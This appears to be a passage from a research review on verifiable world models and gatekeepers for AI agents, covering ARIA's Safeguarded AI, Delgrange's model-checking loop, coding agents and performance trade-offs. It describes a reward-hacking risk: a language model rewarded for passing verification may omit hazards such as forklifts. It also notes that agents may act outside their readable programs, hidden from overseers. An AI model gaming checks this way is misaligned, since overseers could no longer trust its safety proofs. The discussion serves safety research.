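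According to Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA has moved £18 million from training AI to building open-source tools for modelling and proof. ARIA now considers a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than it did before, and concentrates on making society more resilient.

ARIA attributes the change of direction to the speed of AI progress, so the change doesn't show that modelling the physical world is impossible, though it does delay testing whether it can be done. Software is easier to verify than the physical world because a program is already a formal object. An earlier American programme showed that verified software components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Similar successes would support the case for AI-assisted proofs, but they wouldn't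 settle whether anyone can write an adequate model of a hospital or a city.

### Models that agents write and check as they learn

Dalrymple and colleagues leave open who would keep the world model up to date. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Florent Delgrange proposes that agents do this themselves. When an agent meets something new, a language model would write a specification and a world model in the language of the PRISM model checker. A checker would look for violations and inconsistencies, and the language model would use the results to revise its work. The agent would then act, collect new observations and repeat the process.

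Delgrange's example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. If a corridor is blocked, the language model rewrites the program and the checker verifies a new route. If the robot finds a shortcut it has rarely visited, the checker should mark the route as uncertified, because there may be forklifts that the world model doesn't include.

The shortcut is the harder case because a model without forklifts can be perfectly consistent, and leaving them out makes it easier to prove that there won't be collisions. Delgrange therefore wants the agent to keep an estimate of how far its model may differ from reality in each region, but notes that current estimates are conservative and often assume that the data won't change. He also suggests rewarding the language model during training when its programs pass verification. This could teach the language model to leave out forklifts unless the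 reward also depends on how well the programs match observations.

Delgrange's paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments. Saccon and colleagues' robot tasks come close to its central step, although experts had to help with the models. Rodionov's agents revised their models during play but didn't prove anything about them. No experiment described here carries out the whole loop. Delgrange acknowledges that verification could become a bottleneck and that errors could grow from one revision to the next.

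### Coding agents and the cost of a readable model

Much of the dispute about readable models began before AI could write large programs. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post assumed that nobody would have time to name the parts of a model with a billion nodes, an assumption that is now much weaker. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a task estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

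However, the toolkit could be compared with an original version, whereas the only complete reference for a world model is the world, where experiments can be slow or dangerous and rare events may not occur during testing. Wentworth's warning is also more relevant when coding agents write the model, because they can invent a plausible name for every variable, and even a billion readable names wouldn't show that any of them is accurate.

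Proofs are also becoming easier to produce, now that language models can search for them and a trusted program can check the results. Ammann expects that trust will then depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. If writing and proving a model used to take 80 hours and examining its assumptions took 20, making the first part 100 times faster would reduce the total from 100 hours to 20.8, nearly all of it spent on the assumptions.

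Coding agents therefore weaken the argument that readable models take too much labour to write. They have less effect on the argument that such models are too hard to validate, and their effect on Byrnes's forecast is unclear. An AI might organise a billion lines well enough for people to find what they need, or it might write a program that only another AI can follow.

### Whether a competitive agent would stay within the model

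An agent that plans only with a readable model cannot use what its neural networks have learned unless the program includes it. A commenter on Wentworth's post expects systems built from parts with defined functions to be safer but possibly much less capable than systems trained as a whole. Developers could recover some speed by training a fast network to imitate the slow planner, but this would bring back some of the original problem, because the network might not copy the planner faithfully.

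The evidence on performance is mixed. Learned programs helped *PoE-World*'s planner in Montezuma's Revenge. They also helped Rodionov's agents in puzzle games, though the agents used more tokens. But PPO overtook *PoE-World*'s planner in Pong, and PatchWorld's agent did worse at household tasks with a program than without one.

Rodionov's agents could also act without consulting their programs. A competitive agent would probably use its program where exact simulation helps and ignore it where the agent's own judgement is faster or better. A person who read the program would then know only part of what guides the agent.

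A gatekeeper would restrict the agent less, because the agent could reason in any way and would need approval only for its actions. However, the gatekeeper would block safe actions that it couldn't prove safe. In Fulton and Platzer's method, each additional candidate model can remove permitted actions, and a model that accounts for everything people might do could remove most of them. It is an open question how much this would limit a strong agent. Researchers could measure the effect by giving the same language model the same budget with and without the restriction, in tasks much richer than puzzle games.

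If the cost turned out to be large, developers would need a reason to accept it, such as a law that required proof or a customer who demanded it. ARIA's original plan depended on a broad agreement of this kind.
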